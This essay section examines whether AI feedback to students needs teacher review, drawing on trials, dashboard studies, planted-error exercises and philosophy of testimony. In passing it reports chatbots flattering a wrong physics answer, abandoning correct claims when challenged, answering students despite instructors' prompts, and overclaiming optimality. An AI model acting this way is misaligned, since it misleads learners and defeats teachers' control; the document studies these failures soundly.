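When there are too many messages for anyone to read, a teacher can check a random sample, which works well for finding common errors but badly for rare ones. If a share *p* of messages contain an error, a random sample of *n* messages has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of including at least one. The tutors in the first Eedi trial found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, so *p* is about 0.14%. At that rate, a teacher would have to read about 2,170 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

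That is every message from six of the lessons imagined above. A teacher who read 20 random messages after each lesson would need about 108 lessons to read that many, and by then the class would have received roughly 54 errors. At the Munich error rate, 42 comments would be enough. The Eedi rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only five errors, and a plausible range for it gives samples of about 900 to 6,700 messages. The tutors may also have missed some errors, in which case the true rate is higher and errors are easier to find.

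The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. In Munich, two of the 38 exercises produced 64 of the 167 faulty comments. Clustering helps a teacher who reads a few comments on every exercise, but it hurts one who samples a few whole conversations, because each conversation usually covers one exercise and most exercises go smoothly. If the two bad exercises drew an average number of comments, about half the comments on each were faulty, and reading five comments per exercise, 190 in all, would very probably have exposed both problems.

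A teacher who reads a sample of the messages can learn that a prompt or an exercise needs fixing, if the sample is spread across the material. Sampling does little for the student who got the one false explanation in 700 messages, because the teacher will almost certainly not read that message.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

A trial in Sierra Leone offers some of the best evidence that students can learn from AI messages that no teacher has approved. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 12 junior secondary schools. The trial tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini app that leads students through a problem with questions and small steps. Google ran the trial with Fab AI, and an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests.

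The trial covered 48 maths classrooms in grades 7 and 8. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks between October and December 2025. The other classrooms kept their standard maths lessons. Every teacher attended the same one-day training before learning which classrooms would use Gemini, so a difference in training cannot explain the results.

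Teachers in the Gemini lessons set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts for students to type and put questions on the board to help with the conversation, though they did not check messages in advance. Students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, one typing while the other took notes, and swapped roles each lesson. Meanwhile the teacher walked round helping pairs who were stuck, then led a class discussion and summed up. One teacher found this hard to manage because many children struggled with reading and were calling for help "from all angles".

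Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on the final maths test, after adjustment for their earlier scores, which is roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is large because the conversion implies that a typical student in a low- or middle-income country gains only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year.

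Students with higher starting scores gained more from Gemini, by 0.195 for each standard deviation. Grade 8 classrooms gained about 0.35 standard deviations, whereas grade 7 classrooms did slightly worse than their comparison group (−0.078). The grade 7 estimate rests on only 16 classrooms, and the researchers don't explain it. They did not find that the effect depended on students' reading scores or gender. They acknowledge that new classroom technology often widens gaps between students, and say they want theirs to narrow them. A tool that mostly helps stronger students weakens the fairness argument for direct feedback.

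Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 logged messages, or roughly 240 per classroom per lesson. If Gemini wrote half of them, a teacher approving each one would have had about 23 seconds per message, even with students sharing devices.

Another Google model classified the messages, labelling 76.4% of Gemini's replies as questions that guide the student and 2.1% as direct solutions. The guardrail against giving answers away therefore seems to have worked. The analysis covered topics and teaching moves but not accuracy, so a false explanation phrased as a guiding question would have counted as good teaching.

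The Sierra Leone trial compared Gemini lessons with ordinary lessons, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of the preparation, the pair work and the novelty of the tablets. How structured the AI use is probably matters a good deal. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which guided use of AI raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use raised them by only 0.09. The Sierra Leone results support direct feedback in a lesson that a teacher has planned and is supervising in person, but they are much weaker evidence for giving a student the same app to use alone at home.

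### AI comments against teachers' comments on writing

In mathematics, software can supply the model with the right answers. Feedback on writing is harder to generate, and writing is also where teachers' comments take longest to arrive. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* points out that the few trials of direct AI feedback mostly compared it with weak alternatives, such as no feedback or ready-made comments. Doing better than no feedback is a low bar, but it may be the relevant one for a class that would otherwise get none.

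Trials that compare AI feedback directly with teacher feedback tend to be small. In *AI-Assisted Writing Feedback for Enhancing Secondary Students’ Writing Skills*, 60 Turkish high-school students learning English wrote essays for eight weeks, and the group with an AI writing assistant improved significantly more than the group with teacher comments. Junaid's thesis compared teacher feedback, automated feedback and a mixture of the two among 74 foundation-year students at a Saudi university. Students' essays improved in the short term under all three, but Junaid's groups were not fully randomised, so they may have differed from the start.

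Pooling such studies doesn't settle the matter. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025), a meta-analysis that statistically combines earlier studies, analyzes language and writing separately. Results in that analysis varied widely, with an I² of 95%, meaning that nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Students perceived AI feedback slightly less favorably, by 0.20 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 0.27. An average over such different studies is a poor guide to what a particular tool will do in a particular class. The meta-analysis recommends combining AI's reach with human comments.

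For supporters of direct feedback, it is enough for AI comments to be about as useful as a teacher's, because students who get them three weeks earlier can revise more often. But the comments in actual classrooms may be worse than those in the trials. When the teachers in the Colleague AI pilot rated its feedback on assessments, 57% of responses called it clear and usable, 24% vague or unhelpful, and 18% incorrect or misleading.

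Many teachers also seem to prefer AI comments addressed to them over comments addressed to students. In *What kind of student feedback do teachers think is best?*, No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments, reports that teachers found the detailed report on each student, written for the teacher, more useful than the simplified version for students. Their most common request was a summary for the whole year group. The company concludes that they want to give feedback through whole-class teaching, which keeps everyone working on the same thing.

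In the first follow-up, students made good progress on average after receiving feedback, but a significant minority did worse. The feedback may not be the cause, since some students will do worse on a second piece of writing with or without it. Still, anyone who sends comments directly to students needs a way to find out which ones did worse.

### What teacher dashboards show

A dashboard is the usual answer. Colleague AI's dashboard lets teachers read the full log of any conversation, a short AI-written summary of it, or a page that combines many conversations and lists the most common questions, recurring themes and frequent mistakes. Teachers can also join a conversation while it is going on.

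Teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers set up educational chatbots, wanted something similar. They were more interested in who was struggling, which step of the worksheet each student had reached and what the class understood than in whether students were using the chatbot. But they did not want to be overwhelmed with information or watch students too closely.

*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the same tension. Students who think a teacher is reading their chats may stop asking candid questions, and no teacher has time to read them all. The dashboard shows teachers a summary of each session by default and hides the raw chats. This saves time and protects privacy, but the teacher depends on a second AI's account of the student's session with the first.

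In the Colleague AI pilot, teachers compared more than 140 of these summaries with the original conversations. They rated half as needing no changes on any of five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. They found 90% easy to understand, and about two-thirds got full marks on each of the other criteria. The summaries were weaker when a student had written very little or was frustrated with the AI, and a teacher might most want to know about those conversations.

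Several teachers noticed that the reports on individual students described curious students, who had spent their chats testing what the AI could do, as disengaged and in need of extra academic help. A teacher who knew the student would ignore this, but a substitute or a new teacher might not. Liu and eight colleagues wrote up the pilot, and four of the nine work for Colleague AI. They relied on teachers' own accounts and platform logs and did not observe lessons. Their study shows that teachers liked the dashboard, especially the lists of common questions, but not that students learned more because of it.

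A more basic gap is that these dashboards mostly report on the student, while the errors that worry people come from the AI. If a chatbot wrongly taught a student that Spearman's coefficient needs continuous variables, and the student believed it, the summary would probably record a productive conversation about correlation. A list of common questions would reveal the problem only if the explanation confused enough students, and a fluent false explanation may not confuse anyone. Dashboards also leave out whatever students ask a general chatbot on their phones.

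A dashboard helps only if teachers open it. ASSISTments' *Using AI to Close Learning Gaps* quotes a teacher who used its online maths platform and knew the data was there but lacked time "to look at it and figure out what to do next". The organisation then added plain-language AI summaries, and reports that the third of teachers who set the fewest assignments went from about 3 a month to 7, while the heaviest users fell from about 45 to 41. Part of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high figures to drift back towards the average. The figures also measure only what teachers assigned, not whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

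Some teachers read students' chats with AI and make them part of the course. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Mike Kentz, a former teacher who now runs AI Friction Labs, grades students on these chats and caps each one at around ten messages to keep the work manageable. A class of thirty could still produce up to 300 messages, which would take about 40 minutes to read at 8 seconds each. A teacher could do this for an occasional assignment, but not after every lesson.

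### When nobody sees the harm until afterwards

Adults can review chat logs only afterwards, so a student may read something harmful long before any adult does. Two primary-school teachers who had tried chatbots in science lessons raised this problem in interviews for *MinorBench* (2025), a test of how models handle content unsuitable for children. Both thought checking every pupil's chat history by hand was unfeasible. They wanted strong content filters, chatbots that stick to the syllabus, software that flags problem conversations, and continued supervision by teachers.

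The low rates of harmful messages in trials are only partly reassuring. The first Eedi trial found none in 3,617 drafts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,200. At that rate, a class receiving 360 messages a lesson could receive a harmful one every three or four lessons. The actual rate in a narrow maths tutor is probably far lower, but an open-ended chatbot for children would need its own test.

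Alerts can shorten the delay. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is harmful, and that the alert software catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A class that receives 360 messages per lesson would trigger three or four false alarms each lesson and a real one about every 28 lessons. A teacher can check four alerts far more easily than 360 messages, but after about a hundred false alarms for every real one, the teacher may dismiss the real one too. The software could instead hold back a flagged message until someone has read it, which would restore teacher review for the few messages most likely to need it.

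How much the delay matters depends on the harm. A teacher can correct a false statement about fractions the next day with little lost, as long as someone finds it. But if a message encourages a distressed child to hurt themselves, reading the log the next morning may be too late. For that risk, supporters of direct feedback need filters that screen messages before delivery and an adult who is alerted immediately, including in the evening if students can use the tutor at home.

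Follow-up also requires knowing who the student was. The researchers in Sierra Leone removed personal information from the chat transcripts to protect privacy, and pairs of students shared devices, so the transcripts could not be matched to individuals. That was reasonable for research, but a school that relied on such records could discover a harmful exchange and not know which student to talk to.

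The best reply to the objection is that students will still receive unapproved AI messages even if they are banned from lessons. Many students already ask general chatbots for help, and teachers can't read those conversations or set the chatbots' guardrails. A school AI tutor with filters, alerts and records may be safer than a general chatbot, even if it is less safe than having a teacher read every message.

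Eedi's current trial in 28 UK schools will test a version of this arrangement. According to *Bridging the Gap*, the AI opens a conversation after a wrong answer, a human tutor joins when a student asks for help, and teachers receive emails that summarise what the platform has found. The trial compares students who use Eedi with other year groups in the same schools that are not using it, rather than with students whose teachers approve the AI's feedback first. It can reliably detect a difference of about 0.17 to 0.24 standard deviations, so it could miss a smaller benefit. A student who believes a false explanation also has no reason to ask the human tutor for help.

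## The case for making students check AI feedback themselves

A student who asks a chatbot about homework on Sunday evening has no teacher to approve the answer and no dashboard to record it. Some teachers and researchers therefore conclude that students must learn to check AI feedback themselves.

In *Enhanced Bloom's Educational Taxonomy for Fostering Information Literacy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this argument for university students who work with little supervision. Their framework makes evaluating an LLM's output a separate step, between questioning the model and organising the results. They warn that students who lack the skills to do this can get used to accepting unverified information.

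Supporters also argue that checking an explanation helps students learn the subject. Hosseini (2026), in *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes*, cites earlier research in which students learned more by critiquing and revising solutions than by passively receiving feedback. To decide whether an explanation is right, a student has to recall the relevant idea, apply it to the case and look for a step that fails, which takes much more thought than reading a correction. Checking is worthwhile even when the comment is correct, because the student then has a reason to believe it beyond the fact that the AI wrote it. On this view, schools should teach epistemic rigour, the habit of accepting claims for reasons that one can state and test, whether or not they use AI.

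### Committing first and giving reasons

Students can write down an answer, or their own diagnosis of what went wrong, before they see any AI feedback. Once they have read a fluent explanation, it is hard for them to tell whether they would have thought of it themselves. What they wrote beforehand gives them something to compare it with.

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2023 experiment with 97 students in an online graduate data course at the University of Michigan. Students had to write a hint for somebody whose code was wrong. One group worked alone, another could open a hint by GPT-4 at any time, and the third wrote a hint, then saw GPT-4's, then revised their own. About 45% of the hints from students working alone identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25% in the on-demand group and 12.5% in the group that wrote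 their own first. That third group's hints were significantly better than those of the students working alone, but not significantly better than those of the on-demand group.

Some students who committed first still deferred to GPT-4 afterwards. About 39% of those who committed first made at least some changes for the worse, such as giving away the full solution after GPT-4 had done so. One student deleted a correct fix, possibly because GPT-4's hint didn't mention it. The three groups' scores on a later test did not differ significantly, but the comparison included only 55 students, too few to detect a modest benefit.

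A much larger trial included the same practice among many others. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Exam scores, mostly from supervised paper exams, rose by 0.32 standard deviations compared with classes that got the tools a term later. But the instructors also built practice questions, simulations and role-play exercises, and the trial can't show which of these features helped. The rule can also fail, as in one class where the chatbot still answered the discussion questions for students after the instructor had rewritten the prompt several times.

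*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a tool for learning mathematical proof that asks students for an attempt before the AI critiques it. Students who got access earlier scored higher on homework while they could use the tool, but the study found no advantage on the next midterm, which students took without AI.

After the feedback arrives, students can write down why they accept or reject each comment. Karjus and colleagues suggest requiring this rationale because students otherwise have little reason to weigh the advice. In *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), students who adapted an AI suggestion scored no better on evaluating information than students who accepted one unchanged, so editing the AI's words is not proof of thought. Their written reasons were more revealing. A teacher can see from "I rejected this because the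 question uses the second table" that a student has checked something, and from "it sounded right" that the student has deferred to the AI.

Software can prompt students to check AI feedback themselves. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), students edited their work after AI feedback more often when the platform first asked them to select and judge the suggestions (26% against 14%). However, the two versions ran in different years with different models.

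### Testing a claim

A student can test a claim in an AI comment against a textbook, a calculation or an extreme case. Definitions are easiest to check in a textbook. The Munich students who read that Spearman's coefficient is only for continuous variables could have found the error by looking up the coefficient in an introductory statistics book.

Redoing the calculations in a comment is a good way to find out whether it contradicts itself. A student who redid the sum printed in the Munich comment on holiday budgets would have got a different result and known something was wrong. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, give a harder example from a power engineering exam at Georgia Tech. The problem was to choose components and a switching rule that would minimize a circuit's reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. OpenAI's o1 proposed a design and wrote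 that the reactive power could reach 60 or 96 units at the extremes. Putting the model's own component values and switching rule into its own formulas shows that the reactive power never exceeds 48.

The same calculation would not have exposed the more serious error, which was o1's claim that no better design was possible. A better choice of components halves the maximum to 24, but a student had to think of that design to see that the claim was false.

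An extreme case can expose a false idea with hardly any calculation. Suppose a student writes that a ball thrown straight up has zero acceleration at its highest point because it stops there for an instant. The chatbot calls this excellent reasoning because the ball is momentarily at rest and an object that isn't moving can't be accelerating. The comment is clear and friendly, but only half right. The ball's velocity is zero at the top, but acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and velocity can be zero and changing at the same time.

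To test the claim, the student assumes it is true and asks what the ball would do next. The ball has no velocity, and with no acceleration its velocity would not change. The student's reason for the zero acceleration was that the ball had stopped, and that reason would still apply for as long as the ball hung there. So the ball would stay in the air forever. Since balls come down, the claim must be false.

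A short calculation gives the right answer. If we round the acceleration due to gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball is rising at 1 metre per second a tenth of a second before the top and falling at 1 metre per second a tenth of a second after it. Its velocity changes by 2 metres per second in 0.2 seconds, so its downward acceleration is 10 metres per second squared, the same as during the rest of the flight.

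Next, the teacher should have the student find the sentence in the AI's comment that wrongly jumps from "not moving" to "not accelerating", and then rewrite the answer. A book lying on a table is a useful contrast because it has neither velocity nor acceleration, and it stays where it is. The teacher can then ask about a cart that rolls up a ramp, stops and rolls back. A student who has understood will answer, without help, that the cart is accelerating down the slope even at the moment it stops. If the comment came from the school's own software, the teacher should also find out whether other students got the same praise.

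Telling the chatbot that it is wrong doesn't settle which answer is right. Some models change their answers easily when challenged, as the truss tests showed, so a reversal is not evidence for either answer.

### Comparing two explanations

When students can't think of a way to test an explanation, a second one that conflicts with it can show them what to check. Singh and colleagues cite research in which comparing a wrong method with a right one drew students' attention to the features that make the right one work. For the thrown ball, a teacher could put the chatbot's comment next to a textbook paragraph and ask students which sentences contradict each other. That narrows the question to whether an object at rest can be accelerating.

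Graduate students used a version of this for essays in *Writing With Machines and Peers* (Zhu, Wang and Searsmith, 2025). They revised a draft after an AI review, then got reviews from two classmates who used the same rubric, and wrote a reflection after each round. They relied on the AI for meeting the rubric and surface edits, and on classmates for ideas and what mattered in their field. Only ten students took part, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works. Two explanations can also agree and both be wrong, particularly if both come from chatbots.

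### Planted mistakes

As models improve, students encounter errors less often and have less reason to look for them. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for planting mistakes. Models now solve most beginner programming tasks, so students can hand in the code without reading it.

The study covered 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland in 2025. Students described a program in words, GPT-4o mini wrote the code, and the platform ran it against hidden tests. If the code passed, the platform replaced it with a version containing a small bug. For example, a program meant to count the negative numbers in a list counted each one twice. The instructions warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully, but the platform did not reveal which bugs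 were deliberate.

When the first code students received had a planted bug, 68% started by editing it, and their next attempt succeeded about 90% of the time. When the model had made its own mistake, 45% started by editing and about 51% succeeded. The planted bugs were easier to fix because they had been inserted into correct code, and students who edited them typically changed only four characters. Students wrote afterwards that the exercise had helped them practise understanding, reviewing and debugging code.

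However, the exercise mainly trains repair. Students knew from the failed tests that the code was wrong, so they only had to find out where. The student with the thrown ball has no such sign that the AI's praise is mistaken. The study also had no control group, so it can't show whether these students became better at finding bugs than students who had done ordinary exercises.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children set up their own chatbots, and a second model graded their instructions for clarity, precise limits and coherence. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it stayed fluent but became factually wrong, and the interface gave no sign of the change. The errors stopped once the instructions improved. Unmarked errors like these are closer to what people encounter in ordinary use. But the exercise could also teach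 children that a well-instructed chatbot is always right, so a teacher who uses it should point out the false statements before the lesson ends.

Teachers can also use planted errors without special software. In a database course at Pennsylvania State University, Hosseini gave students a weekly exercise called failure-mode analysis, in which they diagnosed faulty AI output, such as a database diagram that broke the rules for linking tables. The 13 students' average on seven questions rose from 4.25 before the course to 6.83 after it. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this gain came from the exercise. Students who take a database course should get better at databases anyway.

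### Defending the work aloud

Karjus and colleagues point out that students can have a chatbot write their reasons and revisions as well as their essays. They ran their students' essays through an AI-text detector, which classed 28% as probably generated and another 12% as mixed. The share classed as probably generated rose from 8.5% in the first assignment to 40.3% in the last. These figures are rough because the detector does not officially support Estonian, although it made no errors on 50 test texts. The researchers suggest tying the use of feedback to writing done in class, to saved versions of the draft, or to brief explanations to a classmate or the teacher.

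In the fullest version of this check, students defend their revised work aloud. They say which comments they followed and which they ignored, then answer an unprepared question, such as what the ball would do if its acceleration really were zero. A student who copied the correction will probably get stuck on that question. At three minutes each, a class of thirty takes 90 minutes, nearly two lessons, so a teacher might hear five students per assignment while the others question each other in pairs.

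### The AI Peer trial

Telling students that the AI is often wrong takes much less effort. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Intuition to Understanding* with AI Peer, a GPT-4o chatbot that they presented as a fallible fellow student. They told students that it could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly.

The researchers randomly divided 165 students in an introductory university physics course into two groups. All took a 30-question test on force and motion, learned which questions they had got wrong, and explained their reasoning on those. One group then discussed each of these questions with AI Peer for three rounds, while the other chatted with the AI about historical figures in physics. Everyone then took the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of the same ideas whose wrong options match common misconceptions. The researchers excluded students who failed an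 attention check or rushed the final test, leaving 141.

| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their mistakes with AI Peer | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed physics history | 51.5% | 62.7% |

The AI Peer group finished 10.5 percentage points ahead, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the control group spent up to 40 minutes on something that could hardly have helped with the test. The result therefore shows that students do better right after discussing their mistakes with this AI than they do without discussing them at all. A textbook, a set of worked solutions or a conversation with a classmate might have done as well. The researchers didn't test students again later, so the gain may not have lasted.

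The trial also can't show that the warning made anyone check, because no group had the same discussions without it. The AI was less error-prone than the warning implied. GPT-4o got about 41% of the first test's questions wrong when it answered them on its own, but its prompt for each discussion included the correct answer. Physics graduate students who read all 822 discussions found that it explained the key concept inaccurately in 11% and made at least one false statement in 20%.

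Students accepted the AI's explanation in 92% of the discussions, including 6% in which they appeared to learn the concept wrongly. Most of the explanations were sound, so accepting them was often right, but the graders' record doesn't show whether students weighed the reasons first.

One finding supports student checking. Students did about equally well on the matching question in the final test whether AI Peer had explained the concept well or badly, and the researchers suggest that thinking the concept through in discussion matters more than the explanation. But only about 90 discussions contained an inaccurate explanation of the key concept, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. The AI also had the correct option, so it may have steered students to it even when its reasoning was poor.

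A school could not truthfully give the 40% warning today, because OpenAI's o3, a later model, scored 83% on the same first test, and current models are stronger.

### What a beginner can check

The strongest objection to student checking is that it requires the knowledge the feedback is supposed to supply. A first-year student can see what is wrong with the comment on Spearman's coefficient only if they can already tell ordinal from metric variables, in which case they hardly need the comment.

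Several studies support having students check AI feedback themselves. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming tended to rely on AI more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37), as did those who were more confident in their programming or who enjoyed hard thinking. Students who over-relied on AI trusted it and were satisfied with its help. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public judged tutoring situations with AI suggestions. When the AI showed only a verdict and the verdict was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public about 76%, so experience helped much less than we might hope.

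The Georgia Tech students were mostly in the last year of their degree or the first year of graduate school. They knew from the exam instructions that o1's solution contained errors, and they had to find, explain and correct them. Even so, seven of the thirty found none of the three errors, and only about a third found all of them. In autumn 2023, most students had found the errors in GPT-4's answers. The exam problems were not identical, but better models probably make errors that are harder to find.

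One of the students solved the problem before looking at o1's solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know what to do next. Committing to an answer first doesn't protect students who make the same mistake as the model. In the example of the thrown ball, the student had also committed to an answer, and the AI's agreement made it seem more certain. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that people who are still learning may have no answer of their own yet, so many beginners can't commit to one. In the Michigan hint-writing study, students who saw GPT-4's hint struggled to find mistakes it had missed. Most overlooked an answer that was rounded to five decimal places, contrary to the instructions.

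Supporters can reply that some checks need much less knowledge than others. To refute the AI's comment about the ball, a student needs to know only the definition of acceleration and that balls come down. Redoing a sum needs only arithmetic. But a student who thinks acceleration is another word for speed can't refute the comment about the ball, so a teacher has to teach the definition first, and should plant errors only in material the class has covered.

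Students can also be protected from an error without correcting it themselves. If they write "I can't confirm this" next to a comment and bring it to class, the teacher has one comment to read instead of hundreds. The teacher is still needed, but can spend a few minutes where expert attention helps most.

Some errors give no cause for doubt, and students can catch those only with a routine, such as looking up every definition and redoing every calculation, however convincing the comment seems. Trials of AI-literacy lessons and of chatbots that prompt checking test whether students can learn such habits and keep them up. The checking would be tedious, because the average student in the Munich mock exam received 34 comments, of which two or three contained an error.

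## The case for keeping feedback a human task

Teaching beginners to check every AI comment takes time they could spend on the subject. Some teachers would rather give fewer comments, each written by a person. Their main objection is that even an accurate comment is worth less to the student when nobody has read the work, and that the teacher loses something too.

### Taking someone's word

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean what we learn by taking other people's word. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that testimony differs from ordinary evidence. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, but a person who tells us the temperature also takes responsibility for being right. We can ask how they know, and blame them if they were careless.

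If a teacher writes that a student's second paragraph contradicts the first, the student can ask which sentences conflict, and the teacher has to point to them or withdraw the comment. No one has vouched for a chatbot's comment, and because some models abandon correct claims under pressure, the student learns little from a retraction.

A teacher who reads an AI draft and sends it under their own name vouches for it, so Moran's argument supports teacher review almost as well as it supports teachers writing the feedback themselves. But a teacher has to read an essay to write a comment on it, and can approve a plausible AI comment without reading the essay.

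An experiment with American seventh-graders suggests that it matters who students think is behind the comments on their work. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), David Yeager and colleagues had teachers mark essays as usual, then attached one of two notes at random. One explained that the teacher was giving comments because of high expectations that the student could meet, and the other said only that the comments were feedback. Among Black students, 17% revised their essays after the neutral note and about 70% after the high-expectations note. This part of the study had only 44 students. The comments were of the same kind in both groups, so the gain came from what students believed about the teacher. A chatbot could print the same note, but it is less clear that a student would believe it.

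Knowing the students also affects what a teacher writes. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* describes a study led by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, in which seven middle-school maths teachers with 521 students used ChatGPT to fit word problems to their students' interests. The teachers repeatedly had to fix the results. For example, a problem about video games in general did not work, but one about a particular game did. Walkington said that adapting the output took no less effort after three years, even with training. The study was small, and it looked at word problems rather than comments on students' work.

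In Eedi's second trial, summaries of students' histories did little to improve results, which is a reason for caution here. But comments on a personal essay, or on the work of a student who has recently stopped trying, probably depend more on the teacher's knowledge of the student than a short maths chat does.

### Whom a beginner can trust

The authority argument starts from the premise that a beginner can't judge an expert's reasons directly, the same problem that defeated many students in the checking studies. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose sensibly between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts (including their credentials), whether the experts have interests or biases, and how often they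 have been right before.

Most of these tests are hard to apply to an AI comment. The arguments are fluent, and Goldman warns that a polished performance can make people seem better informed than they are. Agreement counts for less when the sources aren't independent, so a second chatbot that learned from much the same text adds little. Goldman thinks past success may be the novice's best guide. In his example, novices can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but they can look up on the predicted day. Students can do something similar by checking a maths answer or running a program, but they seldom find out whether a comment on the structure of their history essay was right.

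A school lends its authority to the AI feedback it gives students. Students may know that a chatbot they opened themselves can be wrong, but when the same text arrives through the course website, they can reasonably assume that somebody competent has vouched for it, whether or not anyone at the school has read it. Often the student is the only person who ever reads an AI comment. A textbook also has the school's authority, but every student gets the same text, and editors, teachers and earlier classes have had the chance to find its mistakes.

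Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that we are justified in treating someone as an authority if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out ourselves. The authority's belief then replaces our own reasons instead of being weighed along with them. A student who treats a feedback comment as this kind of authority will drop a correct objection to it.

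Other philosophers think this view asks for too much deference to authorities. Jennifer Lackey objects that if an authority's word replaces all our own reasons, we have nothing left to help us recognise an outrageous claim. She would have us treat experts as advisers. Christoph Jäger argues that a good authority should help us understand, which means engaging our reasons rather than replacing them. Teachers say they want something similar from feedback, and a human or AI tutor that asks good questions might provide it.

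Zagzebski's test is also a problem for people who want feedback to stay human, because it is about reliability. If a model makes fewer mistakes than a tired teaching assistant, a student who wants the truth might be justified in believing the model. Opponents of AI feedback therefore also need Moran's point that being told something by a person is worth more than a reliable reading. People who see feedback as part of a relationship will find this obvious, but it will be hard to accept for anyone who sees feedback only as information.

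Research on young children gives some support to both. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed preschoolers two people naming familiar objects, one correctly and one wrongly. Children who noticed who had been wrong tended to believe the accurate person about the names of new objects. In *Choosing Your Informant* (2009), Kathleen Corriveau and Harris found that children aged three to five preferred to learn from a familiar teacher over a stranger. When the familiar teacher then made obvious mistakes, three-year-olds mostly kept trusting that teacher, while older children, especially five-year-olds, trusted the teacher less.

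So even small children adjust their trust when they can see a mistake. The children in these experiments could see the mistakes because they already knew what a ball or a cup was called. A pupil who reads a false explanation of something new can't check it this way, and relies on whoever presented it.

### What teachers learn by reading

Writing feedback also shows teachers what their pupils understand. In *Inside the Black Box* (1998), Paul Black and Dylan Wiliam argue that assessment is formative only when teachers use the evidence to adapt their teaching. Suppose eleven pupils in a class of thirty calculate ½ + ⅓ by adding the tops and the bottoms, and get ⅖. A teacher marking their work will notice by the third or fourth such answer, and can start the next lesson by asking how adding something to a half could make it smaller. If an AI sent the eleven pupils accurate, friendly corrections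 instead, the teacher might begin multiplying fractions the next morning without knowing that more than a third of the class can't add them.

Software could count those eleven answers and report them on a dashboard, perhaps more reliably than a tired teacher would. This weakens the argument where mistakes fall into known types. Software is less help when a student's reasoning is odd in a new way, or when a teacher is gradually learning who rushes, who copies and who has improved. The trials of AI feedback described so far measured students' results and not teachers' knowledge, so it is still unclear whether teachers who stop reading students' work come to know their classes less well.

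The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner makes a similar argument about lesson preparation in *Efficient ≠ Good*. He argues that teachers come to understand the content and their students by choosing examples and anticipating misconceptions, so a tool that does this for them removes a central part of teaching. Kirschner thinks schools should identify the tasks that teachers have to keep doing and thinking through themselves if their pupils are to learn.

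In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Richard Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at Hult International Business School in London, describes feedback as a pivotal way for students to get "an instructor’s own expertise applied directly to their own learning". If an AI drafts the feedback and the instructor barely engages, students miss one of the main things they came to university for. Copeland adds that many students distrust AI graders, so using them may also damage a university's reputation.

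### Who wants limits

Teachers' unions make the broadest version of the case. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) calls for a moratorium, up to the end of high school, on all student-facing generative AI, meaning AI that students use directly and that produces text or images. It argues that true learning requires "vulnerability, empathy and mutual trust", which nobody can automate. The association has 117,000 members, and its toolkit includes model contract language and resolutions for school committees. The toolkit also lists the loss of union work among the dangers of AI, so by Goldman's fourth test we should examine the union's claims carefully, as we should those of companies that sell AI tutors.

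In CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), Jeff Freitas, president of the California Federation of Teachers, asks the governor for an executive order to keep AI out of classrooms until a law provides training, protects privacy, gives educators a say and forbids replacing them with AI. Because he would let AI in under these conditions, his position is less absolute than that of the Massachusetts union, which says no automated system can replace what educators do with their students.

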